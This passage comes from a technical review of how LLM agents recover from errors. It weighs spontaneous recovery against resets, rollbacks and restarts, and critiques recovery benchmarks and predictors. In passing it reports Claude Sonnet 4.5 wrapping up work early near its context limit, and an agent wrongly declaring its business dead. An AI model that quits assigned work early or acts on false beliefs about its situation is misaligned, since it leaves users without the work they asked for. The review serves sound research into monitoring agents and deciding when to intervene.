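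The raw gap between runs with no failed actions and runs with many was 33 points. Some of those runs probably contained far more than three failures, so this gap isn't strictly comparable with the effect of the inserted failures, but most of it seems to come from task difficulty and lost time. The inserted failures also did no harm to the house, whereas an agent that puts the wrong object in the microwave has a misplaced object to deal with as well as a worse history.

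### Several runs of the same task

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used data from Toolathlon, which ran 22 models three times on each of 108 tasks. In 515 combinations of model and task (22.5%), the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once, so neither the model nor the task can explain the difference in outcome.

For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family. A run's adherence, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the number of tools it shares with that set divided by the number of tools in either. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task.

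The gap in adherence was close to zero for the first half of the run and clear only at the end. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually, and rejects the view that a single early mistake decides the outcome. The late gap could equally be a symptom of some other problem, because an agent in trouble may start trying unusual tools. Adherence is also imprecise early in a run, when the agent has used only a few tools.

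The most striking result concerns consecutive calls. After a call to a tool off the usual path, the chance that the next call was also off it rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1% to about 41%. Lee calls this self-reinforcing drift. Even so, agents went straight back to a usual tool after roughly six in ten of the unusual calls. If 41% is the chance of staying off the path each time, the average departure lasts

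1 / (1 − 0.41) = 1.7 calls

One departure probably does not cause the next. Agents tend to use a tool several times in a row. An agent that reads five files with an unusual tool makes five unusual calls, and the last four look as if earlier ones caused them. Lee compares calls within the same run, which removes differences between runs but not this clustering. An unusual tool is also not necessarily a mistake. The rise was 24.7 points in runs that failed and 20.7 in runs that succeeded, so most of it occurs even when the run succeeds.

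Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could produce both better adherence and success, and proposes testing this directly by branching a run at the point of drift and steering only one copy back to the usual tools. In the same data, retrying a failed tool did not predict success. Agents retried the same tool after about 47% of failures, whether or not the run went on to succeed.

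### Which errors, and which agents

Agents seem more likely to recover from errors that are easy to see. In OS-RecoveryEval, most unaided recoveries at depth 0 came from visible slips and none from planning errors. Silent errors can also last a long time. In the 95 failed team runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the error began a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. That sample contains only failures, so it leaves out errors that agents caught early and fixed.

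In ReInBench, 73.3% of the desktop recoveries with a visible recognition point came within two steps of that point. This doesn't establish that recognition predicts recovery, because the figure covers only errors that ended in recovery. Testing the prediction would also require counting the errors that agents noticed but never fixed. A better experiment would start every run from the same saved error and vary only whether the tool reports it.

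The evidence that reversibility predicts recovery is firmer. In UndoBench, simple retries recovered from 78% of faults that occurred just before the remote system made a change and 21% of those that occurred just after. The workflows and models were the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether the remote system had already made the change.

Yet agents often fail to recover from errors that are easy to reverse. In *PIVOTOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a program with access to the full state of ALFWorld to calculate L, the fewest further actions needed to complete the task. They call an action a pivotal mistake if it raises L or makes the task impossible. Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of those failed runs contained a pivotal mistake. They replayed each of these 72 runs from its first pivotal mistake under different conditions.

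| What happened in the replay | Success |
|---|---|
| The model continued after its mistake | 8% |
| The model chose again at the same turn | 7% |
| The program corrected a later, non-pivotal turn | 17% |
| The program corrected the mistake | 59% |
| The mistake stood, and the program chose the next two actions | 58% |

When two good actions followed the mistake, the model did as well as if it had never made it, but it almost never found those actions on its own. Giving it a second try at the same turn didn't help either, so its failure to recover was not due to bad luck in choosing an action.

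Time since onset predicts recovery, but the relationship may not be entirely causal. Unaided recovery in OS-RecoveryEval fell steadily as takeover depth increased, perhaps partly because harder errors last longer. Someone deciding when to step in can still use elapsed time, but should not infer that acting sooner makes a hard error easier to fix.

The choice of model also matters, though perhaps less consistently than average recovery rates suggest. Duan and colleagues looked at tasks where three desktop agents all made errors and at least one recovered from all of its own. All three did so in only 7.8% of these tasks, while just one did in 52.9%. Chance alone could produce a similar pattern. If each agent independently had a 40% chance of recovering fully in any task where all three made errors, the figures would be about 8% and 55%. With one run per model and task, the data can't distinguish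 model-specific strengths from luck.

It is unclear whether reasoning helps outside the running-sum task. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that reasoning models were much more accurate than ordinary ones, but that both kinds did worse on later parts of an answer when they had got more of the earlier parts wrong. This seems to contradict the result for Qwen3, but the study observed natural mistakes instead of planting them. A hard question could therefore cause errors both early and late in an answer, even if a reasoning model's early errors had no effect on its later ones.

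Results from two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether general ability predicts recovery. In Recovery-Bench, GPT-5 recovered best of five models despite a low score from a clean start. In OS-RecoveryEval, the rank correlation between ordinary success and recovery was 0.89. With only six agents, a random ordering would give a correlation at least that high about one time in 60.

Much of the disagreement between the benchmarks probably comes from the range of ability among the agents tested. Agents in OS-RecoveryEval completed between 5% and 85% of tasks from a clean start, and an agent that can hardly do the tasks will rarely recover in them. In Recovery-Bench, GPT-5's clean-start score was less than 15 points below the best. Even in OS-RecoveryEval, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered slightly more often than GPT 5.5. General ability predicts that strong agents will recover more often than weak ones,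 but it is a poor guide to which of two strong agents will recover better. The benchmarks also differ in whose mistakes the agents face, since each agent in OS-RecoveryEval restarted from its own failures.

### Does one recovery help with the next?

Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from recovering. They paired every error in ReInBench that ended in recovery with each error that began after that recovery in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing in the wrong field twice, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs where the types differed.

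The difference is large, but every pair begins with a recovery, so there is no group of agents without the experience to compare them with. Without such a group, an agent that learns nothing can produce the same numbers. Imagine two equally common types of error. An agent always recovers from 90% of the first type and 30% of the second, whatever has happened before. Among pairs that begin with a recovery, the later rate is then

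same type: (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

different type: (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 45%

If an agent recovered from an earlier error, that error was probably of a type that is easy to recover from, and if the next error is of the same type, it is probably easy to recover from too.

The times to recovery don't show whether agents recover faster when they repeat a type of error. In 79.4% of same-type pairs where both errors ended in recovery, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one. That figure includes ties, which must be common because the median recovery takes two steps. If 59% of pairs were ties and the rest split evenly, the figure would be about the same even if recovery didn't get faster.

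It is also odd to treat a repeated error as evidence of learning. The *AutoVend* agent made and fixed the same impossible requests twice, which would count as a successful same-type pair. To test for learning, researchers could save a run at the later error and restart it twice from that point, once with the earlier error and recovery in the history and once with neutral text of equal length in their place.

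### Predicting recovery when the error occurs

Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, to help decide whether to interrupt an agent after an error or wait. It receives the task and up to five steps ending at the error, including any screenshots. Small classifiers trained on past errors use the text, the images, and both together to estimate the chance of recovery. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, separately estimates how hard it will be for this agent to recover from the error. ReCoF combines these estimates, taking into account which model is running the agent.

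Duan and colleagues trained and tuned it on 787 desktop errors and tested it on 238 from other tasks. The main score is Macro-F1. Precision is the share of ReCoF's predictions of non-recovery that are right, and recall is the share of actual non-recoveries that it catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for recoveries, so a method can't do well by always predicting the more common outcome. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the published percentages imply 63 test errors, of which 40 ended in recovery. A method that always predicted recovery would be right 63% of the time but have a Macro-F1 of only 39%.

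ReCoF scored 73.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 73.0% for Kimi K2.5. For Sonnet 4.5, it identified about 15 of the 23 non-recoveries and raised six or seven false alarms. The steps leading up to an error clearly contain some information about whether the agent will recover.

It is less clear how much ReCoF adds. For Sonnet 4.5, just asking GLM-5.3-Flash for a prediction scored 72.9%, with almost the same accuracy as ReCoF. The biggest gain, 11.3 points, was for Kimi, which had only 18 non-recoveries in the test set. The spread that Duan and colleagues report comes from refitting parts of the method and doesn't include the uncertainty from such a small test set. GLM-5.3-Flash also helped draft the ReInBench labels, so its predictions may share some of the annotators' tendencies.

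Duan and colleagues gave the predictor the step where the error occurred. A live monitor would first have to find that step, and language models are poor at this. The researchers also did not test whether interrupting the agents in the cases ReCoF flagged would have helped.

### A proposed law of recoverability

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, make a much bolder claim, that one formula predicts how well any agent recovers from tool failures. They define an efficiency score, ES, as

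ES = RR / (1 + λC)

RR is the share of runs that succeed, C is the cost in tokens relative to the highest cost observed, and λ, set to 0.5, is the weight given to cost. What they want to predict is expected recovery regret, ERR. This is an agent's average loss minus the loss of the best possible recovery policy, where the loss adds up unresolved tool failures and token costs and gives later steps less weight. The law is

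ERR = (1 − ES) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is 0.9, so the predicted regret is ten times the shortfall in efficiency. Because the best possible policy is unknown, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu use the best method they tested for each benchmark and model as the reference. The first four columns below are their results, and the last is each reported regret minus the lowest one.

| Method | ES | Predicted regret | Reported regret | Reported minus lowest |
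|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 | 5.30 |
| ToolBench | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 | 3.15 |
| ToolReflect | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 | 2.44 |
| CRITIC | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 1.58 |
| FORTIFY | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 0 |

Predicted and reported regret agree to within 5%, but the reported values don't fit the paper's definition of regret. Regret compares a method's loss with that of the best method, so the best method should have a regret of zero. FORTIFY is the best method here, yet its reported regret is 1.87. Different winners on different benchmarks can't explain this, since Vuddanti and Chittiprolu say that regret falls as efficiency rises on every benchmark. If the reported values are losses without the reference loss subtracted, the last column is the true regret, and the law is off by 23% for the weakest method and 100% for the strongest, though it would still fit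 the differences between methods fairly well.

The derivation is also close to circular. It assumes that the expected loss is proportional to 1 − ES, which is most of what the law asserts, and it absorbs the unknown constant into the definition of the score. Some relationship was bound to appear, because failures and cost raise the loss and lower the score, and both measures come from the same kind of runs. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu concede that the shared reference may explain part of the close fit and that they have not tried a different one.

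The law would be of little use for long-running agents even if it held. RR is the success rate of whole runs, so it doesn't distinguish runs that recovered from an error from runs that never made one. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu also exclude cases where a repair changes the agent's later behaviour through memory or other lasting state, though they call such cases unavoidable in autonomous use.

### Training agents to recover

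If training improves an agent's recovery from mistakes, that is better evidence about what causes recovery than any correlation, but only if the set of mistakes stays the same. Wang, An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with an extra reward for actions that the environment accepts. It succeeded in 52.4% of ALFWorld runs with at least one failed action, compared with 21.0% under the ordinary reward. But the agent trained with the extra reward made errors in fewer runs, and its remaining errors may have been milder or in easier tasks.

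He and colleagues avoided this by testing every version of their agent on the same 72 pivotal mistakes. They first trained Qwen3-8B with a common method in which a model learns from guidance on its own attempts. The model learned not to repeat its mistakes, and the median probability it gave to the wrong action fell from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. But the probability of the right action stayed below 1% at every one of those turns. Overall failures fell from 79% to 56% of tasks, while failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The model rarely recovered from a mistake during training, so it had almost no examples of recovery to learn from.

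Their own method, PivotOPD, adds the missing examples. A larger model reads each practice run, picks out turns where the student model seems to have gone wrong, and names a better action. Preventive training steers the student towards that action. Recovery training leaves the mistake in place, has the larger model name a good action for each of the next two turns, and trains the student on responses that lead to those actions. The student is not given the larger model's suggestions during testing.

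For the test, He and colleagues replayed each run up to and including the mistake, then let the agent continue alone. They did this eight times per mistake and counted the agent as recovered if it completed the task within the 30-turn limit.

| Training | Recovery rate | Mistakes handled better than before | Mistakes handled worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | | |
| Standard guidance | 20.3% | 20 | 4 |
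| Prevention only | 45.8% | 47 | 6 |
| Prevention and recovery | 72.7% | 60 | 0 |

Prevention training alone accounts for more than half of the improvement, although it didn't cover how to continue after a mistake. Being better at the task also helps an agent continue from a bad position, which fits the link between general ability and recovery. The further 27 points from the full version are good evidence that recovery is partly a separate skill that an agent can learn. However, the full version also received more guidance from the larger model, so a stricter comparison would give the prevention-only version the same amount of extra practice.

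The 72 mistakes all came from failed runs of the untrained model. The trained agents might rarely make these mistakes and might recover less well from the ones they still make. The result also does not yet extend beyond short simulated tasks. He and colleagues also improved a model's score on real software problems by 3.2 points, but without recovery training, because the guidance applied only to the last action of a run.

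Better recovery made less difference to ordinary performance. With a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, adding recovery training to a strengthened form of prevention raised success in ALFWorld from 72.5% to 73.7%, probably because prevention had already removed many of the mistakes the agent would have had to recover from.

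## Comparing spontaneous recovery with resets, rollbacks and restarts

Whether a developer should wait for an agent to recover depends on the alternatives. The harness can clear the agent's context, restore its files to an earlier state, or restart the task, and each option discards something different.

### What each strategy keeps and discards

| Strategy | What the model sees next | Environment |
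|---|---|---|
| Continue | The whole history, or as much as fits | As the agent left it |
| Trim | Only the recent messages | As the agent left it |
| Summarise | A summary of the history | As the agent left it |
| Reset with notes | The task and a set of notes | As the agent left it |
| Roll back | The history up to a saved point, perhaps with a note about the abandoned attempt | As it was at the saved point |
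| Restart | The task, perhaps with notes from earlier attempts | As it was at the start |

Suppose a developer had stepped in at message 300 of the Gemini vending run, after the agent had wrongly declared its business dead. If the agent had continued without any change, the declaration would have stayed in its context until newer text replaced it. Trimming would have removed the declaration sooner, perhaps along with the email about the delivery. A summary would probably have kept the false belief and dropped the evidence against it, because the same model writes the summary. Notes for a reset could have the same problem, though the risk is lower if the harness fills them in from the bank balance and the list of orders. A rollback to the morning of the failed attempt would have removed the false belief, but the agent might have made the same attempt again. A restart would have erased every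 sale since day one.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how the coding agent Claude Code summarises its context, a process called "compaction". The model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, drops redundant tool outputs, and continues with the summary and the five most recently opened files. Anthropic warns that aggressive summarising can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. It considers deleting old tool results one of the safest ways to save space. That is probably true while the agent is on track, but after a derailment an old tool result may be the only text that contradicts the agent's mistake.

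Anthropic came to rely on resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic reports this in an account of building applications over several hours, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April. Summarising the context did not fix the problem, so the harness cleared it entirely and started a fresh agent with a structured handover of the current state and next steps. The resets made the harness more complex and used extra tokens and time. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, so the developers removed the resets, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says had become "dead weight", and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic summarising.

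These accounts don't report success rates with and without resets, so they can't show how much resets helped. They do show that a comparison on one model may not hold for its successor. *Scaling Managed Agents* also describes a way to make trimming less risky, in which the harness keeps a complete log of the run outside the model's context and can fetch any part of it later.

### Does clearing the context help?

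In their running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues trimmed Gemma 3 12B's context to its most recent turns. The fewer turns they left in, the longer the model kept the sum correct. This fits their account of self-conditioning, since a shorter window contains fewer old mistakes.

The task suits trimming unusually well because the model needs only the last total, the next word and the dictionary. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed window works only when nothing important lies far back. Trimming can also make an existing error permanent. A model that sees every turn could, in principle, add up all the words again and find the error, but a model with a trimmed window cannot do this once the last correct total has dropped out. In the three-state model, trimming lowers the error rate q on this task but may also reduce the recovery rate r to zero.

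*ContinuityBench* interrupts runs whether or not they are in trouble, so its results give an idea of how much an unnecessary reset reduces success. Interruption removed about a third of the successes of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on customer service, personal apps and command-line tasks. The resumed agent gets either no account of the earlier work, a structured summary, or the summary plus every earlier action. Good notes may reduce the loss, but the summary alone often did at least as well as the full history, possibly because of "over-steering from richer context", one of the problems in the resumed runs.

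Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, makes a theoretical case for clearing the context before every retry. Let p be the chance that a first attempt succeeds, and p′ the lower chance for each later attempt made with the failed ones still in view. Then

success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p) · (1 − p′)^(K−1)

Yang fits this to results for a coding agent, Verdent, which solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. That gives p′ = 11.3%. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, Verdent would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the shortfall to the failed attempts in the context.

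The formula matches the data exactly only because it has one free parameter and one result to fit. The same figures can arise even if old context does no harm. An agent that always solves 73% of the tasks and has an 11.3% chance per attempt on the other 27% would also solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang's other data make this explanation more likely. USEagent, which retried from a clean start, solved 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, when independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to task difficulty, which could also explain Verdent's. The advice that clearing the context is "always beneficial" follows from the assumption that old context can only do harm.

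### Continue or start again?

A restart gives up whatever the original run would have achieved. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, count this loss explicitly, using 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents. In their simulation, a policy stops some runs after 20,000 tokens and replaces each with another recorded attempt at the same task. Let C be 1 if the stopped run would have solved the task within the token limit and 0 if not, and let G be the average success of its possible replacements. Then

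change in successes from one restart = G − C

Both attempts share the same token limit. If the limit is 75,000 tokens and the first attempt uses 20,000, the replacement has 55,000 left, so a solution that takes 60,000 counts as a failure.

Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens than either kind of restart in 216 of the 224 settings tested. With the 75,000-token limit, restarting the half of the runs that a predictor had scored lowest solved 5 to 8 percentage points fewer tasks than letting them continue. The predictor was no better than chance at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It therefore replaced runs with others that were no more likely to succeed, and each replacement had fewer tokens available.

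This is good evidence against restarting on an early hunch. It is less relevant to an agent that is clearly off course, because most of the runs in the simulation were not known to be in trouble. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, started from failed runs instead. They rebuilt the exact environment at many points in 47 failed coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B. From each point, they let the agent continue repeatedly with whatever remained of its 100 steps. Let V be the share of these continuations that succeed, and R the share of fresh runs that succeed within the same number of remaining steps. They call the first point where

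R − V ≥ 0.10

the restart point. Thirty of the runs had one, at step 7 on average. Shen and colleagues then made eight real restarts for each, and 39% succeeded, compared with 26% for continuing.

The true advantage may be smaller than 13 percentage points, because the experiment used points in the runs where continuing had looked poor in a limited sample, and new measurements seem to have been taken only for the restarts. Every original run had failed, yet the same agent solved the task 26% of the time from these points, so a failed run doesn't show that the agent's position was hopeless.

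Locating these points took about 331 continuations per run, which is far too many for a live system. Rules that needed less computation did worse than never restarting. Always restarting at step 10 lowered expected success by 7 points, and restarting at the step a judge model had marked as the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8. False alarms account for part of the drop with judge models, since two of the judges marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

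A restart can keep some of the stopped run's work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used a small monitoring model to stop coding runs that seemed to be failing. The same agent then tried again without the old conversation, either from scratch or with the option to inspect and apply the stopped run's code edits. With the monitor set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts, 66.8% with restarts from scratch and 71.8% with the optional edits.

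The same alarms triggered both kinds of restart, so the five-point difference between them probably comes from the saved edits. The comparison with no restart is less fair because each restarted run received a fresh budget. Still, the difference between the two kinds of restart suggests that it can be useful to keep an agent's files even when discarding its reasoning.

The amount of finished work also matters. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, interrupted Qwen3 30B with a single temporary failure, such as a tool error, and compared several ways of continuing, including a rollback to the start of the user's current request. The table gives their results for a tool error about 70% of the way through.

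| Strategy | Correct runs | Mean energy per run | Energy per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28 of 30 | 1,711 J | 1,833 J |
| Continue | 24 of 30 | 1,208 J | 1,510 J |
| Continue, with the tools' actual state in the error notice | 26 of 30 | 1,337 J | 1,543 J |
| Roll back | 27 of 30 | 1,295 J | 1,439 J |

The last column divides the energy used by all runs, including failed ones, by the number of correct runs. Restarting produced the most correct runs, continuing used the least energy per run, and rolling back used the least energy per correct run, though some of these differences are within the noise. Across all types of failure, restarting used 22% less energy per correct run than continuing when the failure came early, and continuing used 24% less than restarting when the failure came late.

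To explain the reversal, let S be the energy already spent, E the energy of a fresh run, and Δ any extra energy that continuing uses beyond the E − S that should remain. With success rates p(R) for restarting and p(C) for continuing, restarting is cheaper per correct run when

(S + E) / p(R) < (E + Δ) / p(C)

Early in a run, S is small, so a modestly higher success rate can justify repeating work. These faults were temporary and occurred in tasks that the model had solved in all three trial runs, so a fresh start was very likely to work. That is not true of the tasks on which agents usually derail.

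### Rolling back the files and the context

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files together each time the model makes a decision. The agent can choose an earlier point to return to, and the harness then restores the context and files from that point and adds a note the agent wrote about what it learned from the abandoned attempt.

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of images, six of them deliberately damaged, without changing the originals. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite the damaged files. When the agent continued from there, it made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. When it restarted, it got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 new attempts met every requirement. When it rolled back to just before it ran the program,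 it kept the repairs, recovered the original files and finished the task.

Zhuang and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of the two strategies. They copied the final states of 50 failed runs and resumed each one both with and without the ability to roll back. Agents recovered in 30% of runs with rollback available and 8% without it. All of them received a message about the repeated failure, so none of these recoveries was spontaneous. Each original run had failed the same check five times in a row while continuing, so the sample includes only cases where continuing had already failed repeatedly.

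Removing parts of the method shows why the files and the context belong together.

| Version, using GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full rollback with a note | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No rollback at all | 62.2% |
| No note | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. Rolling back only the context leaves the agent with a history that no longer matches its files. Without a note, the agent loses what it learned and can repeat the mistake.

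Some of the full version's lead may come from extra work, because the experiment set no limit on steps or tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its lead over continuing was 4.4 points, or about four tasks. Kadu and Krishnan, in *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, show how much computation can matter. Their method revises the agent's approach every three steps and diagnoses the problem after five low progress scores in a row. It raised Qwen3-8B's success in ALFWorld from 35.1% to 75.4%. But LATS, an existing method that searches through alternative actions, came within 2.7 points when it had the same amount of computation, so most of the 40-point gain was available without the new method.

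### When rollback fails

A rollback can't remove a fault that the saved state already contains. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed team runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Coding agents often go wrong before they change any files. In 35 of the 47 failed runs that Shen and colleagues studied, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit. Most of these drops came at steps that only read something, so restoring the files would change nothing. Restoring the context may not help much either, since the agent can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same evidence. In ALFWorld, He and colleagues found that retrying the mistaken turn worked no better than carrying on.

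Rollback also can't undo effects outside the harness's control. AgentRewind restores the files in the agent's workspace but can't recall a message or cancel a request to an outside service.

Restoring the context can create a new error. Suppose an agent saves its state, pays a supplier, then derails and rolls back. The payment remains, but the agent has lost its record of it, so it pays again. Ordinary software guards against this by giving each request a key, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes the request afresh each time, and different wording may produce a different key. An agent can also repeat an action without a rollback when an acknowledgement goes missing, as in UndoBench.

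A safer harness would keep a list of the agent's actions on outside systems where a rollback can't erase it, and have the agent check the live system before repeating one. The log that Anthropic keeps outside the context could hold this list.

### A fair comparison

None of these studies compares all the strategies from the same derailments with equal resources. An experiment that did so could work as follows.

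1. Define derailment in advance and include every case that fits, even in runs that later succeed.
2. Save the context and environment a fixed number of steps after onset, say 5 and 20.
3. Make a copy for each strategy and give every copy the same remaining budget of steps, tokens and time. Writing notes, restoring files and repeating work all use up this budget.
4. Give every copy the same information about the error. If the reset agent hears that something went wrong, one group of continuing agents should hear it too, while another hears nothing. Only the uninformed group measures spontaneous recovery.
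5. Repeat each continuation at least ten times.
6. Apply the same interventions to healthy runs, to measure the harm from false alarms.

The experiment should measure lost work and side effects as well as success. Lost work is anything that was correct at the branch point but was missing at the end or had to be redone. To count side effects, the experiment needs simulated outside services, such as a bank, whose records survive when the agent's environment is rolled back. Otherwise, if the agent made a payment before the rollback and repeated it afterward, the rollback would erase the record of the first payment and hide the duplicate.

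Ten repeats still leave a standard error of up to 16 percentage points for a single saved state, so conclusions have to come from many states. Saving states during the run is also important. Shen and colleagues had to rebuild theirs by replaying recorded commands, which reproduced the original run in only 70 of 94 cases.

### How long to wait

Duan and colleagues describe the response to an error as a choice between waiting and intervening, which the harness can make again during the run. An agent that has been off course for longer is usually less likely to recover soon.

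Take two invented kinds of derailment. In 70% of cases the agent recovers with a chance of 0.4 per step. In the other 30% it is stuck, and recovers with a chance of only 0.01 per step. The harness can't tell them apart at first. If the agent has not recovered after n steps, the probability that it is stuck is

P(stuck) = 0.3 · 0.99^n / (0.3 · 0.99^n + 0.7 · 0.6^n)

This gives 30% at onset, 84% after five steps and 98% after ten.

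A high probability of being stuck doesn't settle the matter, because a reset has its own cost. Let c be that cost in steps, including the notes and any repeated work, and assume for now that a reset always succeeds. The chance h that the agent recovers at the next step is

h = 0.01 · P(stuck) + 0.4 · (1 − P(stuck))

Waiting one more step uses one step and has a chance h of saving c steps. The harness should therefore wait while h · c is greater than 1 and reset once h falls below 1/c.

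| Cost of a reset | When to reset |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | At once |
| 5 steps | After 2 steps |
| 10 steps | After 5 steps |
| 20 steps | After 7 steps |
| 50 steps | After 9 steps |
| 100 steps or more | Never |

The last row follows because even a stuck agent recovers, after 100 steps on average. When a reset takes 20 steps, following the rule loses an average of 9.7 steps per derailment, compared with 20 for resetting at once and about 32 for never resetting.

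The rule is easy to adapt. If a reset works only half the time and the harness can repeat it, the average number of steps needed to reset doubles. If each step off course carries a 5% chance of damage that takes 40 steps to clean up, each step of waiting sets the agent back three steps on average instead of one. The harness should then reset when h falls below 3/c, so a 20-step reset should come after three steps instead of seven. A predictor such as ReCoF could replace the 30% chance of being stuck with an estimate for the particular error. If that estimate were 60% and there were no risk of damage, the 20-step reset should come after four steps.

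### Recoveries that intervention hides

To apply the rule, a developer needs recovery rates from runs that nobody interrupted. In these invented derailments, a harness that resets the agent after seven steps would record a recovery in 70% of cases, and one that waits 100 steps would record 89%. Of the derailments that the first harness reset, 63% would have recovered by step 100 anyway. Resetting them may still be right, because those recoveries are slow. A study will underestimate how often the agent recovers on its own if it counts every reset as a failure to recover, and will overestimate the value of resets if it assumes that every successful reset was necessary.

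With a fixed limit of seven steps, an analyst can treat the resets as cut-offs and estimate recovery correctly up to that point, but not beyond it. If the harness instead resets agents that look stuck, the remaining agents are the ones most likely to recover, so treating the resets as ordinary cut-offs makes the estimated recovery rate too high.

Excluding spontaneous recoveries biases a comparison in favour of restarting. In a small separate experiment, Panigrahy and colleagues tested wrong actions that the tool had accepted without reporting an error. After early errors, 3 of 13 continued runs succeeded, compared with 12 of 13 restarted ones. The analysis left out runs in which the agent corrected itself, which would have counted in favour of continuing.

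A harness in daily use could avoid most of this by leaving alone a random tenth of the derailments that reach the limit and giving each of them ten times the weight in the analysis. In the invented example with a 20-step reset, this would add about two steps to the average number lost per derailment. The developer would have to exempt any run in which waiting could do serious harm, so the estimate would not cover those runs.
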